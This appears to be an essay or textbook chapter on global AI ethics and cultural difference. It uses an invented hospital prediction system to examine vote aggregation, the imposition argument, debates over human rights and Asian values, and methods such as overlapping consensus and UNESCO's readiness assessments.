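The people affected by a rule have a claim to be heard, since they live with the results and know things that outsiders don't. But a rule affects some people more than others. A patient whose illness an AI system misses has more at stake than a taxpayer who helps to pay for the system, and weighting their answers equally ignores this difference. Some of the people most affected, such as small children and unconscious patients, can't answer a survey.

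Giving more weight to informed people makes sense when the disagreement is about facts, such as how often the system is wrong. It is riskier when informed people also differ from everyone else in other ways. AI developers know more about prediction systems than most patients do, but they may also gain from selling them. The hospital could avoid choosing between the two groups by explaining the system's error rate to a random sample of patients before asking for their views.

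Ethicists have spent more time on moral arguments and are more likely to notice a bad one. But Savulescu and colleagues point out that philosophers' intuitions are also vulnerable to framing, and that their backgrounds can be highly unusual. Relying on philosophers alone could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Experts seem much more useful for examining reasons, which others can then judge for themselves, than as extra votes.

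Equal weighting seems the fairest default, but it could apply to people or to countries. If each person has one vote, India and China together have more than a third of the total. Giving each country one vote instead would make an Icelander's opinion count several thousand times as much as an Indian's. The Moral Machine's global averages give more weight to places where more people happened to play, so they follow neither rule. The countries in its cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each.

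### Adding up the answers

Even when everyone agrees on whose views count, the result can depend on the method used to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines the views of different people, from moral aggregation, which combines different moral considerations. A hospital that combines people's rankings of privacy and accuracy is doing social aggregation, but it may treat the result as if it settled how much each principle matters.

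Suppose the managers ask 100 people which principle should win when privacy, accuracy and explanation conflict. Everyone within each group gives the same ranking.

| Group | People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 | Privacy | Explanation | Accuracy |
| Relatives | 35 | Accuracy | Explanation | Privacy |
| Staff | 25 | Explanation | Accuracy | Privacy |

If the principle with the most first choices wins, the hospital should put privacy first, with 40 votes against 35 for accuracy and 25 for explanation. Another reasonable method gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third:

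privacy: 40 × 2 = 80

accuracy: 35 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 95

explanation: 25 × 2 + 40 × 1 + 35 × 1 = 125

Now explanation wins easily and privacy comes last. In a run-off, accuracy wins. Explanation is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices, and the staff's votes then go to accuracy, which beats privacy by 60 to 40. Counting first choices rewards a principle with committed supporters, while points reward one that most people can live with. The rankings don't show which of these matters more, so the managers should choose a method before they see the answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the one that favours their own principle.

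Averaging can also treat minorities badly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse the proposal to average the preferences of Moral Machine users. In their model, each person's preferences are an arrow whose direction determines which outcomes that person prefers, and the car follows the average arrow. There are two groups, and everyone within a group agrees. If the minority's share of the population is α and the angle between the two groups' arrows is φ, the average arrow lies at an angle θ from the majority's, where

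tan θ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority gets its way in θ/φ of the cases on which the groups disagree. This share falls as the groups disagree more often. With a minority of 30% and arrows at right angles, the groups disagree on half of all cases, and the minority gets its way in about 26% of those. If the angle is 150 degrees, they disagree on five cases in six, and the minority's share falls to about 13%.

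Those figures depend on people answering honestly. If people exaggerate to pull the average towards their own view, the majority can cancel out whatever the minority reports because it has more people. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every disputed case whenever the two sides' answers settle into a stable outcome. People within real groups differ more than those in the model, but Feffer and colleagues argue that these differences don't remove the problem.

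One alternative is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody would gain by lying, and over many cases a 30% minority would win about 30% of the disputes. This works less well for a single decision with high stakes. In the survey about the hospital's faulty system, 15% of patients wanted to wait, so the patients who speak the minority language would have a 15% chance of getting a system that detects their illnesses. Feffer and colleagues would rather have people on both sides discuss the disagreement and look for an outcome they can all accept.

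## Is it wrong to apply the same principles everywhere?

A hospital's patients, relatives and staff might agree on a rule, then find that a global framework requires a different one. Some critics think it would be wrong to make them change it, however good the framework's principle is. Their reasoning, the imposition argument, goes roughly like this:

1. Societies differ in their ethics of AI.
2. No society has the standing to overrule another society's ethics.
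3. Global frameworks carry the norms of some societies and not others.
4. So it is wrong to apply those frameworks to every society.

Surveys support the claim that societies differ. But on most questions, people within a country differ from each other much more than national averages do, so few societies have a single ethics of AI that anyone could overrule. Counts of who wrote the frameworks suggest that most carry the norms of a few societies, although a wider group wrote UNESCO's text.

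The claim about standing is harder to assess because it could mean either that each society's ethics is right for that society, so outsiders who disagree are mistaken, or that outsiders have no authority to interfere even when they are right. For example, a man may correctly believe that his neighbours feed their children badly and still have no right to take over the cooking.

### Goffi and Wong

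Emmanuel Goffi, a philosopher of AI, makes the most combative version of this argument. In *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony* (2021), Goffi describes a race for dominance in AI in which those who can't win with technology compete with norms instead. Goffi's main example is the European Union, which the paper calls a "moral crusader". "Cosm-ethics", a play on "cosmetics", is Goffi's word for using the vocabulary of ethics to make commercial or political interests look better.

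Goffi concludes from the EU's own documents that the EU wants trust mainly as a means to sell. The 2019 guidelines present trustworthiness as an ethical requirement, but also as something people need before they will use AI. The EU's 2018 strategy names the take-up of AI as one of the main challenges for European competitiveness. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the expert group behind the guidelines, similarly called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry".

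These documents show that the EU had a commercial reason to promote its principles, but that doesn't make the principles wrong. Goffi tries to supply the missing step with Kant's view that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. On this view, following norms that someone else has set has no moral worth, and Goffi infers that complying with AI standards can't make a system ethically acceptable. But this confuses whether a person deserves credit with whether what they do is acceptable. If a hospital protects its records only because a regulator forces it to, the records are just as safe, even though the hospital may deserve no credit.

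Goffi also argues that universal values do not exist, because if they did, nobody would have to struggle to agree on global rules. That doesn't follow either, because people who share a value can still need to agree on rules. Drivers everywhere want to be safe, for example, but they still need a law about which side of the road to use. Goffi's view is also inconsistent, since the same paper cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a UNESCO declaration to show that everyone must respect cultural diversity.

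Goffi's other complaints are more persuasive. In a commentary for Beyond the Horizon, Goffi writes that Western authors offer solutions to a minority's problems as though everyone had those problems. Goffi also describes the debate as practically closed to the public, even in Western countries. If so, a nurse in Lyon had no more say in the frameworks than a nurse in Lagos, and "the West" is too broad a term for the people imposing them.

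Pak-Hang Wong's criticism is more moderate. Some people propose to govern AI through human rights, because these are meant to be universal and enforceable. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) argues that supporters of this approach have neglected culture, so it is philosophically incomplete and may not apply straightforwardly outside the West. Drawing on Wong, Coeckelbergh explains that Western countries often shape the human rights agenda and that people interpret the same right in conflicting ways. Cultures that put the community first may not consider individual rights important. But Wong wants to improve the human rights approach, not abandon it, and is at least as worried about governments that use culture as an excuse to escape it.

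### Four complaints

Suppose a foreign donor offers to pay for the invented hospital's prediction system, but only if the patient alone consents and hears the result. Four people at the hospital object:

- A doctor thinks the rule is right in the donor's country but wrong here, even for patients in the same circumstances.
- A nurse thinks the rule may be a good one, but resents that nobody at the hospital had a say in it.
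- A clerk points out that many patients share a phone with relatives, so a "private" message will reach whoever picks it up.
- An accountant notices that the donor will accept only systems with a certificate that no company outside the donor's country holds.

These are complaints about truth, consent, local knowledge and power. Goffi, like many critics, makes all of them at once, but evidence for one doesn't support the others. For example, the donor could satisfy the accountant by accepting other certificates, but that wouldn't address the nurse's complaint.

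Only the doctor relies on relativism, the view that culture alone can make the same rule right in one place and wrong in another. The nurse relies on the idea that people should have a say in the rules they live under, which many universalists accept. The clerk may fully agree with the donor about privacy but knows more about phones. The accountant thinks it is unfair to use an ethical rule to win business, and would presumably think so anywhere.

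### The anthropologists change their position

People had a similar argument about human rights long before AI. In 1947, a United Nations commission under Eleanor Roosevelt was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a critical response, which appeared under the name of the association's executive board as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). Herskovits asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings and not just express the values of Western Europe and America. The answer rested on three propositions:

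- People develop their personalities through their culture, so anyone who respects individuals must also respect cultural differences.
- Science has found no way to rank cultures by quality, which supports respect for the differences between them.
- Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's morals will apply less well to mankind as a whole.

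Herskovits was thinking of colonial powers, which had used talk of a "white man's burden" to justify exploiting people and denying them control of their own affairs. This is a powerful complaint, but it doesn't depend on the claim that values are relative. If rulers harm people by telling them that their way of life is inferior, rulers everywhere have a reason to stop. The proposition about science is weaker. Even if no method can show that one culture is better than another, it doesn't follow that people should respect them all, since they could just as well respect none.

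*AAA Statement on Human Rights and Steward's Response* reprints a reply by Julian Steward, an anthropologist at Columbia University. Steward doubted that the association really meant to approve of the caste system in India or the racial caste system in the United States. Herskovits had suggested that where a state oppresses its citizens or conquers its neighbours, people could appeal to deeper values in its culture. Steward suspected that this was a loophole to exclude Nazi Germany, and called it "the fatal breach in the dyke". Once anthropologists condemn one society's practices, they have to say where they draw the line. Steward also pointed out that the statement was itself a value judgment, although Herskovits had denied any scientific basis for making one.

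The American Anthropological Association later reversed its position. In 1999 its members voted to adopt the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which takes the Universal Declaration as a baseline. Under it, people may live by their own culture as long as they don't reduce other people's capacity to do the same. When any society denies its members or others that opportunity, the association has a duty to "protest and oppose" the denial.

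The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* partly returns to the view in the 1947 statement. It says that Herskovits wrote that statement in a personal capacity, and that people only later came to treat it as something like an official position. The association still holds that human rights belong to everyone, but adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another, and that all interested parties should help write the laws. Over about seventy years, the anthropologists largely dropped their objection about truth but kept those about consent and power.

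### Bangkok and "Asian values"

In spring 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), 35 countries took part. In their Bangkok Declaration (United Nations, 1993), the governments reaffirmed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and described human rights as "universal in nature". They added that people should bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. Many people remember the Bangkok Declaration as a rejection of universal rights, despite this reaffirmation.

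They also opposed "the imposition of incompatible values", human rights conditions on development aid, and double standards. The last two are complaints about power. An Indonesian delegate said that aid conditions were based on the assumption that violations happen only in countries that receive aid. To accuse donors of a double standard, the delegate had to assume that the same standard applied to donors and recipients.

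Pat Walsh, who worked for an Australian aid organisation, was more critical, describing the declaration in *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (1993) as "more a manifesto about states rights than human rights". Walsh may not have been neutral, since the Asian states had vetoed Australia's full participation in the meeting, but the declaration repeatedly refers to sovereignty and non-interference.

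Governments also disagreed with one another. China, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia wanted a more flexible idea of human rights, while Japan twice said it would consider recipients' human rights records when giving aid. More than 100 non-governmental organisations from Asia and the Pacific also attended, and they stated in their own declaration that universal standards "are rooted in many cultures" and that nobody should tolerate cultural practices that violate them. In June, the Vienna conference took account of the Bangkok text, but the *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) still declared the universal nature of human rights to be "beyond question".

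The wider dispute was about "Asian values", whose best-known advocate was Lee Kuan Yew, a former prime minister of Singapore. Advocates claimed that Asian cultures put order and discipline above freedom, so political and civil rights matter less in Asia than in the West. Lee also argued that authoritarian government helps a country to develop.

The economist Amartya Sen (1997) answered both claims in his lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values*. On development, he objected that Lee had chosen convenient examples. Singapore and China had grown fast under authoritarian governments, but Africa's fastest-growing country was democratic Botswana, and systematic studies found no clear relationship between authoritarian rule and growth. The policies that had helped East Asia, such as better schooling, land reform and openness to trade, did not require repression. He added that no independent democracy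 with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine.

On culture, Sen pointed out that Asia has about 60% of the world's people, too many to share one set of values. He split the modern idea of liberty into two parts, that personal freedom matters and that everyone should have it equally. Aristotle valued freedom but denied it to women and slaves, so ancient Europe, like ancient Asia, had only parts of the idea. The Indian emperor Ashoka, who reigned in the third century BC, taught respect for every sect in carved inscriptions. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that nobody should be interfered with because of religion.

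Even Confucius, whom the other side often cites, advised a disciple to tell a prince the truth even if it gave offence. He also approved of a father who covers up for his son and a son who covers up for his father. Loyalty to family and obedience to the state, the two supposed pillars of Asian values, can therefore conflict. A ministry would struggle to justify seeing the hospital's predictions about its citizens by citing Confucius on the family.

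This history shows that tolerance is not foreign to Asia, but it doesn't show how common tolerance was. Sen admits that Akbar's tolerance had limits. The same decrees ordered officials to return a young Hindu woman to her father if she had left home for a Muslim lover.

Sen's more important argument is that the people whose rights are in dispute are themselves Asian, so nothing the West has done wrong can weaken their claim. A prisoner in Asia has a right not to be tortured, regardless of who first wrote about that right or which foreigners support it.

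That is convincing for torture, but it doesn't help much with AI. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) borrows the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between "thin" rights, such as freedom from slavery and genocide, and "thick" rights, which lack universal agreement. Governments that violate thin rights seldom admit it or cite culture as a defense. People who disagree over thick rights often accept the same rights but rank them differently. A ban on using AI to select an ethnic group for killing would protect a thin right. The rule that only the patient hears a prediction protects a much thicker one, so someone could agree with everything in Sen's lecture and still side with the eldest son.

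### Can a relativist object to imposition?

Steward's objection applies to more than the 1947 statement. If relativism is true, a duty to tolerate other cultures binds only the cultures whose norms include it.

In Herskovits's own history, most peoples are content to live and let live, but Europeans and Americans had an evangelical religion and a philosophy of absolute values, which encouraged them to change everyone else. If those were their norms, a relativist seems to have to conclude that the colonisers acted rightly by the only standards that applied to them. The relativist could answer that the colonisers also broke their own norms, since they professed equality but practised discrimination. But that would condemn only the hypocrites, and the relativist would still have to accept that a sincere coloniser did nothing wrong.

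A relativist could instead hope that every culture happens to value tolerance, but the evidence isn't encouraging. Sen quotes Alberuni, an eleventh-century Iranian scholar who studied India, on the contempt that Hindus and Muslims felt for each other's customs. Alberuni thought such contempt for foreigners was "common to all nations".

A better strategy is to add a principle, such as that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we can justify it to them. This gives a good argument for tolerance. But the principle has to apply to the crusader too, even if the crusader's culture rejects it, so it's universal.

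None of this shows that relativism is false, but it does mean that people who think imposition is wrong for everyone need a universal principle to say so. Human rights law already contains some universal principles, and *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) treats cultural rights as part of that law. A community that found an AI system was displacing its language could appeal to those rights without claiming that morality differs from place to place.

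### Who speaks for a culture?

The imposition argument also depends on someone saying what a society's ethics is, usually its government. In Bangkok, officials and campaigners from the same region gave opposite answers. *The Asian Values Debate and the Moral Synthesis Goals of Comparative Philosophy* compares disputes between cultures with one between a Vermonter and a Texan over the death penalty. People can draw the boundaries of a moral community in many ways, and many of the disagreements between communities also occur within them.

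A society's rule can feel imposed to a member who disagrees with it. If the hospital turns down the donor's money and keeps telling eldest sons first, a patient who wants to hear her own result must still live under a rule she rejects. The people enforcing it are much closer to her than the donor. The law professor Lan Cao notes that people often defend practices that deny women freedom and equality as "tradition" and "culture".

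The declaration by 100 campaigning organisations shows that not everyone in these societies shared the official view. It doesn't show how many Asians agreed with them, and the organisations may not represent Asia any better than its governments do, since they may be more urban and educated than the people they speak for. For the most serious wrongs, the number of dissenters hardly matters, because even a single prisoner can have a complaint about torture. Numbers matter more when the hospital is choosing between sending a letter and arranging a meeting.

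Governments can also use culture as an excuse. Wong writes that an official can say the local culture lacks some value, such as privacy, or has a conflicting one, such as a belief in state intervention. The *Asian Human Rights Charter (1998)*, a statement by Asian campaigners, calls theories of Asian values "a thin disguise" for the authoritarianism of Asia's governments.

Researchers can check some of these claims. For example, China's own AI principles protect privacy, and Chinese survey participants ranked it near the middle of 11 principles, so an official who said that privacy means nothing in China would have to explain both facts. It also matters whether people can safely disagree, because if a ministry jails its critics, other people's silence is poor evidence that they share its values.

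But a claim used as an excuse can still be true, so a suspicious motive is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it. A government may talk about community to protect its own power and still describe its citizens' values correctly. Similarly, the EU may promote privacy to help its companies and still be right about privacy.

Coeckelbergh argues that rigid universalism risks becoming a new colonialism, but that extreme relativism leaves people in different cultures with no basis for criticising one another. Cultural differences are a real challenge for global AI ethics, but they don't by themselves justify giving up on it. Coeckelbergh adds that geopolitics may be a bigger obstacle than culture. The United States and the EU invoke human rights in their competition with China, while China invokes social stability and rejects Western approaches, so each side can easily dismiss the other's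 ethics as strategy.

This is sensible, but the hospital still needs a way to tell a real difference from an excuse. It could start by asking who loses out if it makes an exception. If the managers want to tell families first because "patients here prefer it", the patients lose out, so the managers should hear about that preference from patients and not from their sons.

### What happens without common rules?

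Societies that reject common principles for AI may still be unable to live by their own, because many of them import AI systems with settings that someone else chose.

Staying out of global ethics does little to keep out AI systems built on foreign norms. Suppose the invented hospital's country refuses all foreign frameworks and writes no rules of its own. The hospital buys a system that sends results to the patient's phone, stores records on the company's servers abroad and flags illnesses at a threshold that suited the company's first customers. The hospital then follows the norms of the company's engineers and has no agreed principle to cite against them. APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, warns that AI systems are becoming "gatekeepers of culture and identity".

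A country could write its own rules instead, but it might not be able to enforce them. Risse's *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* argues that AI rules can serve human rights only if they have "governance reach", meaning that whoever writes them can also enforce them on the leading builders and users of AI. If the hospital's country accounts for 0.5% of a company's sales, the company may prefer to leave the market. Fifty such countries account for 25% of its sales, so if they all adopt the same rule, the company will probably comply. Common rules can therefore protect countries that couldn't enforce their own against a large company.

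But if the countries that export AI also write the common rules, everyone else gets both the settings and the rules from those countries, which is roughly what Goffi fears. So the problem of defaults is a good reason to have some common rules, but not necessarily the existing ones, and they needn't be identical in every detail. For example, one rule could require companies to disclose their settings and let buyers change them.

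### What would answer each complaint?

The complaint that a principle is false needs an argument beyond the principle's being Western. The doctor could argue that patients suffer when they hear bad news alone. If that's true, it also counts against the rule for similar patients in the donor's country. Critics of Western individualism may well be right that an ethics that ignores families is mistaken. But it would then be mistaken in Boston as much as in Dhaka, and the remedy would be to revise the principle for everyone, not to exempt the countries that complained.

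The complaint about consent gets stronger as a rule becomes harder to refuse. The Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* partly answers it by noting that every country is party to at least some UN human rights treaties. But governments, not patients, joined those treaties, and banning torture doesn't commit a government to a rule about medical predictions. To answer the nurse, the donor would have to keep the rule open to change while consulting the people who must live under it, including those whose own families or officials would rather leave them out. The donor would also have to let the hospital refuse the rule without losing essential funding. If the hospital's managers want a family-first rule, they owe patients similar consultation and a similar freedom to refuse.

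The complaint about local knowledge is the easiest to answer. Someone has to test the rule where it will apply and fix what doesn't work. At the hospital, a conversation in the clinic would protect the patient's privacy better than a message to a shared phone. The principle can stay the same, but the donor would have to pay for the test and listen to the clerk.

Judging the complaint about power requires evidence of who gains from the rule. To answer the complaint, the donor should accept equivalent certificates from companies elsewhere and follow the rule in its own hospitals. Ministries that ask for a cultural exemption should face the same scrutiny, because they may gain from the exemption too. If the rule still protects patients once the donor's companies no longer profit from it, the accountant has no reason left to oppose it.

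## How can shared principles leave room for difference?

The donor and the hospital may never agree about whose ethics is right, but they could still agree on a rule. Philosophers have proposed several ways to reach such agreements, which we can compare using two requests to the invented hospital. A patient's employer and her eldest son each ask what the AI system predicted about her. Nearly everyone would refuse the employer unless the patient had consented, but people disagree about whether to tell the son.

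### The same principle for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies could live under the same basic principles. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because the state should not judge beliefs. Each side would keep the principle even if it gained power, unlike a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win.

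Rawls was thinking mainly of the citizens of one democracy. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor extended the idea to whole civilisations in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He argued that countries can share a norm of conduct without sharing the justification for it or the legal form that enforces it. For example, some reforming Buddhists in Thailand supported human rights because Buddhism teaches non-violence and makes people responsible for their own enlightenment.

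Turning the employer away looks like a norm that people could share in this way. Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher in Kant's tradition, argues in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002) that consent matters largely because it protects patients from deception and coercion. A hospital that collects a woman's records for her care and then informs her employer has deceived her. An Islamic argument could start from the Quran, which forbids believers to spy on one another, or from the rule "no harm, no harassment", which is central to Abdulaziz Sachedina's *Islamic Biomedical Ethics* (2009). That rule is relevant because the employer might harm the woman by dismissing her.

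Ubuntu, a southern African ethic, supports the same norm with a different argument. In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu explains ubuntu through the saying that a person is a person through other people. Someone with ubuntu is diminished when others are humiliated, so a clerk who reveals a sick woman's condition to her employer harms a community that includes the clerk.

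Confucian ethics starts from people's roles. Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes judging an AI system by whether it helps people meet the obligations of their roles, such as parent, child or engineer. Zhu discusses a robot that works with autistic children. Parents and doctors who trust it too much may pay less attention to the child's treatment and so neglect their own roles. By the same standard, a hospital that helps an employer get rid of sick workers fails in its role as a carer.

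These arguments are independent, so the agreement is stronger than if everyone had copied one text. The traditions may also have more in common than their reputations suggest. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott cites Joseph Chan, a political theorist in Hong Kong, who holds that Confucianism can support several human rights. Gabbott also notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mentions duties to the community, which resembles the Confucian value of harmony.

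The agreement ends when the son calls. Under O'Neill's argument, he could hear the prediction only if his mother had agreed. Ruiping Fan, a Confucian bioethicist, argues in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997) that East Asian medicine has its own principle of autonomy, under which the family makes decisions together. On that view, telling the son does not breach confidence. Tutu calls social harmony the greatest good, which is a reason to involve the family but also a reason not to act without the mother's knowledge. Someone using Sachedina's rule would ask whether the news or the silence would harm her more, which is partly a medical question.

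Confucians could also disagree among themselves. Zhu's approach might favour telling the son so that he can look after his mother. But the traditional hierarchy puts parents above children, which gives him a reason to do as she wishes. This is complicated by the *Book of Rites*, an ancient Confucian text, which says that a widow should follow her son.

Pak-Hang Wong has objected that norms shared for different reasons may be too thin to have any ethical content. The ban on telling employers does have ethical content, because it would stop something a hospital might be tempted to do. But the objection is fair for the son's request, where the traditions share only a general concern for the patient. Scholars' arguments, such as Fan's about what Confucian medicine requires, also shouldn't be treated as reports of what patients want. Most Chinese patients in the pooled analysis wanted to know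 their diagnosis.

### Agreement on cases without a theory

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes this mainly among judges, who often reach the same verdict from different starting points and justify it with precedents and modest rules instead of a theory of justice. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had seen something similar in the 1970s while working with a commission on the ethics of American research on human subjects. Its members usually agreed on what researchers could do to children or prisoners, but gave different reasons.

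Gabbott describes a paper in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China apply this idea to AI. They argue that people can often agree on specific statements while disagreeing about abstract principles, and that misunderstanding causes much of the mistrust between East and West. For example, in an English translation of China's 2017 AI plan, China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, took this as a plan to dominate the industry. According to Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, China only meant to become one of several global centres. Concrete cases, such as "the hospital told her employer", are harder to mistranslate.

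Suppose the invented hospital gives a committee of patients, relatives and nurses four cases, and they reach these verdicts:

- The patient has named her son on a form. The nurse may tell him.
- The patient has written that her son must not know. The nurse may not tell him.
- The patient is unconscious and needs an urgent decision. The nurse may tell the family.
- The patient has left no instructions and her son calls. The committee can't agree.

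This is progress because the hospital can make most of the hard cases easy by asking patients at registration. But some patients will leave the form blank. A court can wait for a hard case and decide it narrowly, whereas the developers of an AI system have to choose in advance how it will handle thousands of blank forms. Committee members may also agree because they share a prejudice, and the prejudice may go unnoticed if nobody has to give reasons.

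### One value with several interpretations

Charles Ess treats individual and family privacy as two interpretations of one norm. This approach is called *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one". Applying it requires naming the shared value, showing how each local practice serves it, and rejecting the practices that don't.

How someone defines a value settles most of the argument. Suppose the hospital defines privacy as keeping information among the people who care for the patient. Telling her son then respects her privacy if he helps care for her. If privacy instead means her control over information about herself, telling him without asking her violates it. Both definitions are reasonable, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

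Clancy has applied *pros hen* pluralism to social credit in China. Social credit is more a loose collection of blacklists, financial records and local schemes than a single score for every citizen, despite its reputation. People who ignore court judgments, for example, can lose the right to buy plane tickets. A pluralist could argue that such lists and American credit scores both help strangers trust each other, in societies with different institutions. That is plausible for some parts of the system, since courts and lenders in many countries keep records of people who don't pay.

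If "trust" is vague enough, almost any practice can be said to serve it, even a scheme that marks people down for criticising officials. Trust between strangers is different from a government's trust that its citizens will obey, and a defence that confuses the two excuses too much. One safeguard is to ask whether the practice serves the shared value for the people it burdens. A debtor who can see the entry against her, challenge it and clear it by paying is in a very different position from a critic who can regain her rights only by keeping quiet.

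### Principles that come from exchange

The methods so far take each culture's values as given and look for common ground between them. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) argues that values can also emerge from contact between cultures. Fairness in AI, for example, might combine Western ideas of distributive justice with Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity. Younas compares the result to a mosaic, in which each piece stays distinct but contributes to the whole.

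Younas uses Linking AI Principles, a database of more than 100 AI ethics frameworks, as evidence. Ten themes recur across cultures, Younas finds, including fairness, privacy, sustainability and long-term responsibility, and the frameworks' references to one another are treated as a sign of dialogue. But Younas derived the themes by interpreting the project's keywords, and did not count how often each theme appears in different regions. The references are also weak evidence of dialogue, since a ministry may cite the OECD's list after merely copying it. A principle whose meaning changed between drafts because people from different cultures had discussed it would be more convincing evidence.

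Younas also argues that many traditions don't see the arrival of a powerful new being as a catastrophe, which might make people in those traditions less fearful of advanced AI. One example is the Dajjal, a deceiver in Islamic accounts of the end times. This is an odd choice, because Muslims traditionally pray for protection from him.

Still, discussion can produce rules that nobody had in mind at the start. Suppose a patient wants to hear her result and her son fears she will hear it alone. They might agree that she should hear it with a relative of her choice beside her. Younas wants people from different traditions to shape principles together from the beginning, but presents this as an orientation rather than a procedure. The managers would still need to know whom to invite and what to do if the meeting ended without agreement.

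Coeckelbergh also wants principles to come from dialogue. The proposal draws on the religious thinker Raimon Panikkar's view that no culture is complete by itself, and on the American philosopher John Dewey's view of ethics as an unending experiment. Coeckelbergh calls this vision "relational". People depend on one another and on the rest of nature, so a global AI ethics should consider those relationships as well as individuals. The Māori, for example, see all life as connected, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person on the basis of that view.

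At the hospital, this approach would draw attention to the daughter-in-law who will do most of the nursing, and to the electricity that the prediction system uses. Neither appears on an ordinary consent form. But listing more interests doesn't settle how to rank them. If the daughter-in-law needs to know about the illness and the patient doesn't want her to, the managers still have to disappoint one of them.

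Coeckelbergh doubts that open dialogue can succeed while nationalism and war divide governments. States could instead make a contract based on self-interest, accepting a few minimal rules because everyone would be worse off without them. This seems more achievable, but Rawls would call it a truce, so a state might drop the rules once it expected to do better alone.

### A minimum with local rules above it

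International bodies often set a minimum that applies everywhere and let each country make its own rules above it. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* highlights two of these minimums in UNESCO's Recommendation: bans on using AI for social scoring and for mass surveillance. China adopted the text along with the other member states. Chinese officials could argue that their social credit schemes are not social scoring in UNESCO's sense, while critics could say that some of them plainly are, and the Recommendation created no court to settle the dispute.

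UNESCO also helps countries apply the Recommendation through readiness assessments. Each assessment includes a national consultation and examines the country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and infrastructure. More than 70 countries were taking part by late 2025, according to UNESCO (2025).

The published findings are mostly about local circumstances. In Senegal, farming and environmental models trained on data from French-speaking urban areas worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in urban areas. Chile's ministries lacked clear arrangements for sharing data. Findings like these would help the clerk who worries about shared phones, because they show where a reasonable principle will fail without local changes. They would be much less useful to Fan and O'Neill,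 who disagree about what the principle should be.

It is harder to find out what the assessments changed. Chile is the most promising case. UNESCO consulted more than 300 people there and recommended ways to update the national AI policy. In May 2024, the government published an updated policy and proposed an AI law. But updating the policy was one of the project's aims from the start, so Chile might have made similar changes without the assessment. Elsewhere, the reports mainly identify work still to do. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) reports that India needs stronger legal frameworks, and OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that Cambodia has no finished national AI strategy.

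Larger meetings in 2026 produced broader and vaguer agreements. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. IT-Online reports that governments had prioritized capacity-building in their written submissions, while most other groups had prioritized safety. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise and risks, unequal resources, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request for firm prohibitions, including one on social scoring, but none of the four areas includes a prohibition. Governments will meet again in New York in May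 2027.

In September, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on the Carolina Principles for emerging technologies. The principles call for investment in research, faster commercialisation and easier adoption, and the accompanying statement calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over how they govern technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the principles would work "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). This flexibility probably made them easier to accept, but it also means they can't help a hospital choose between two countries' consent laws. The agreement also didn't settle who should write more detailed rules. China's representative wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

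Britain wants something more demanding. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. It will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, which amount to the following:

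- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

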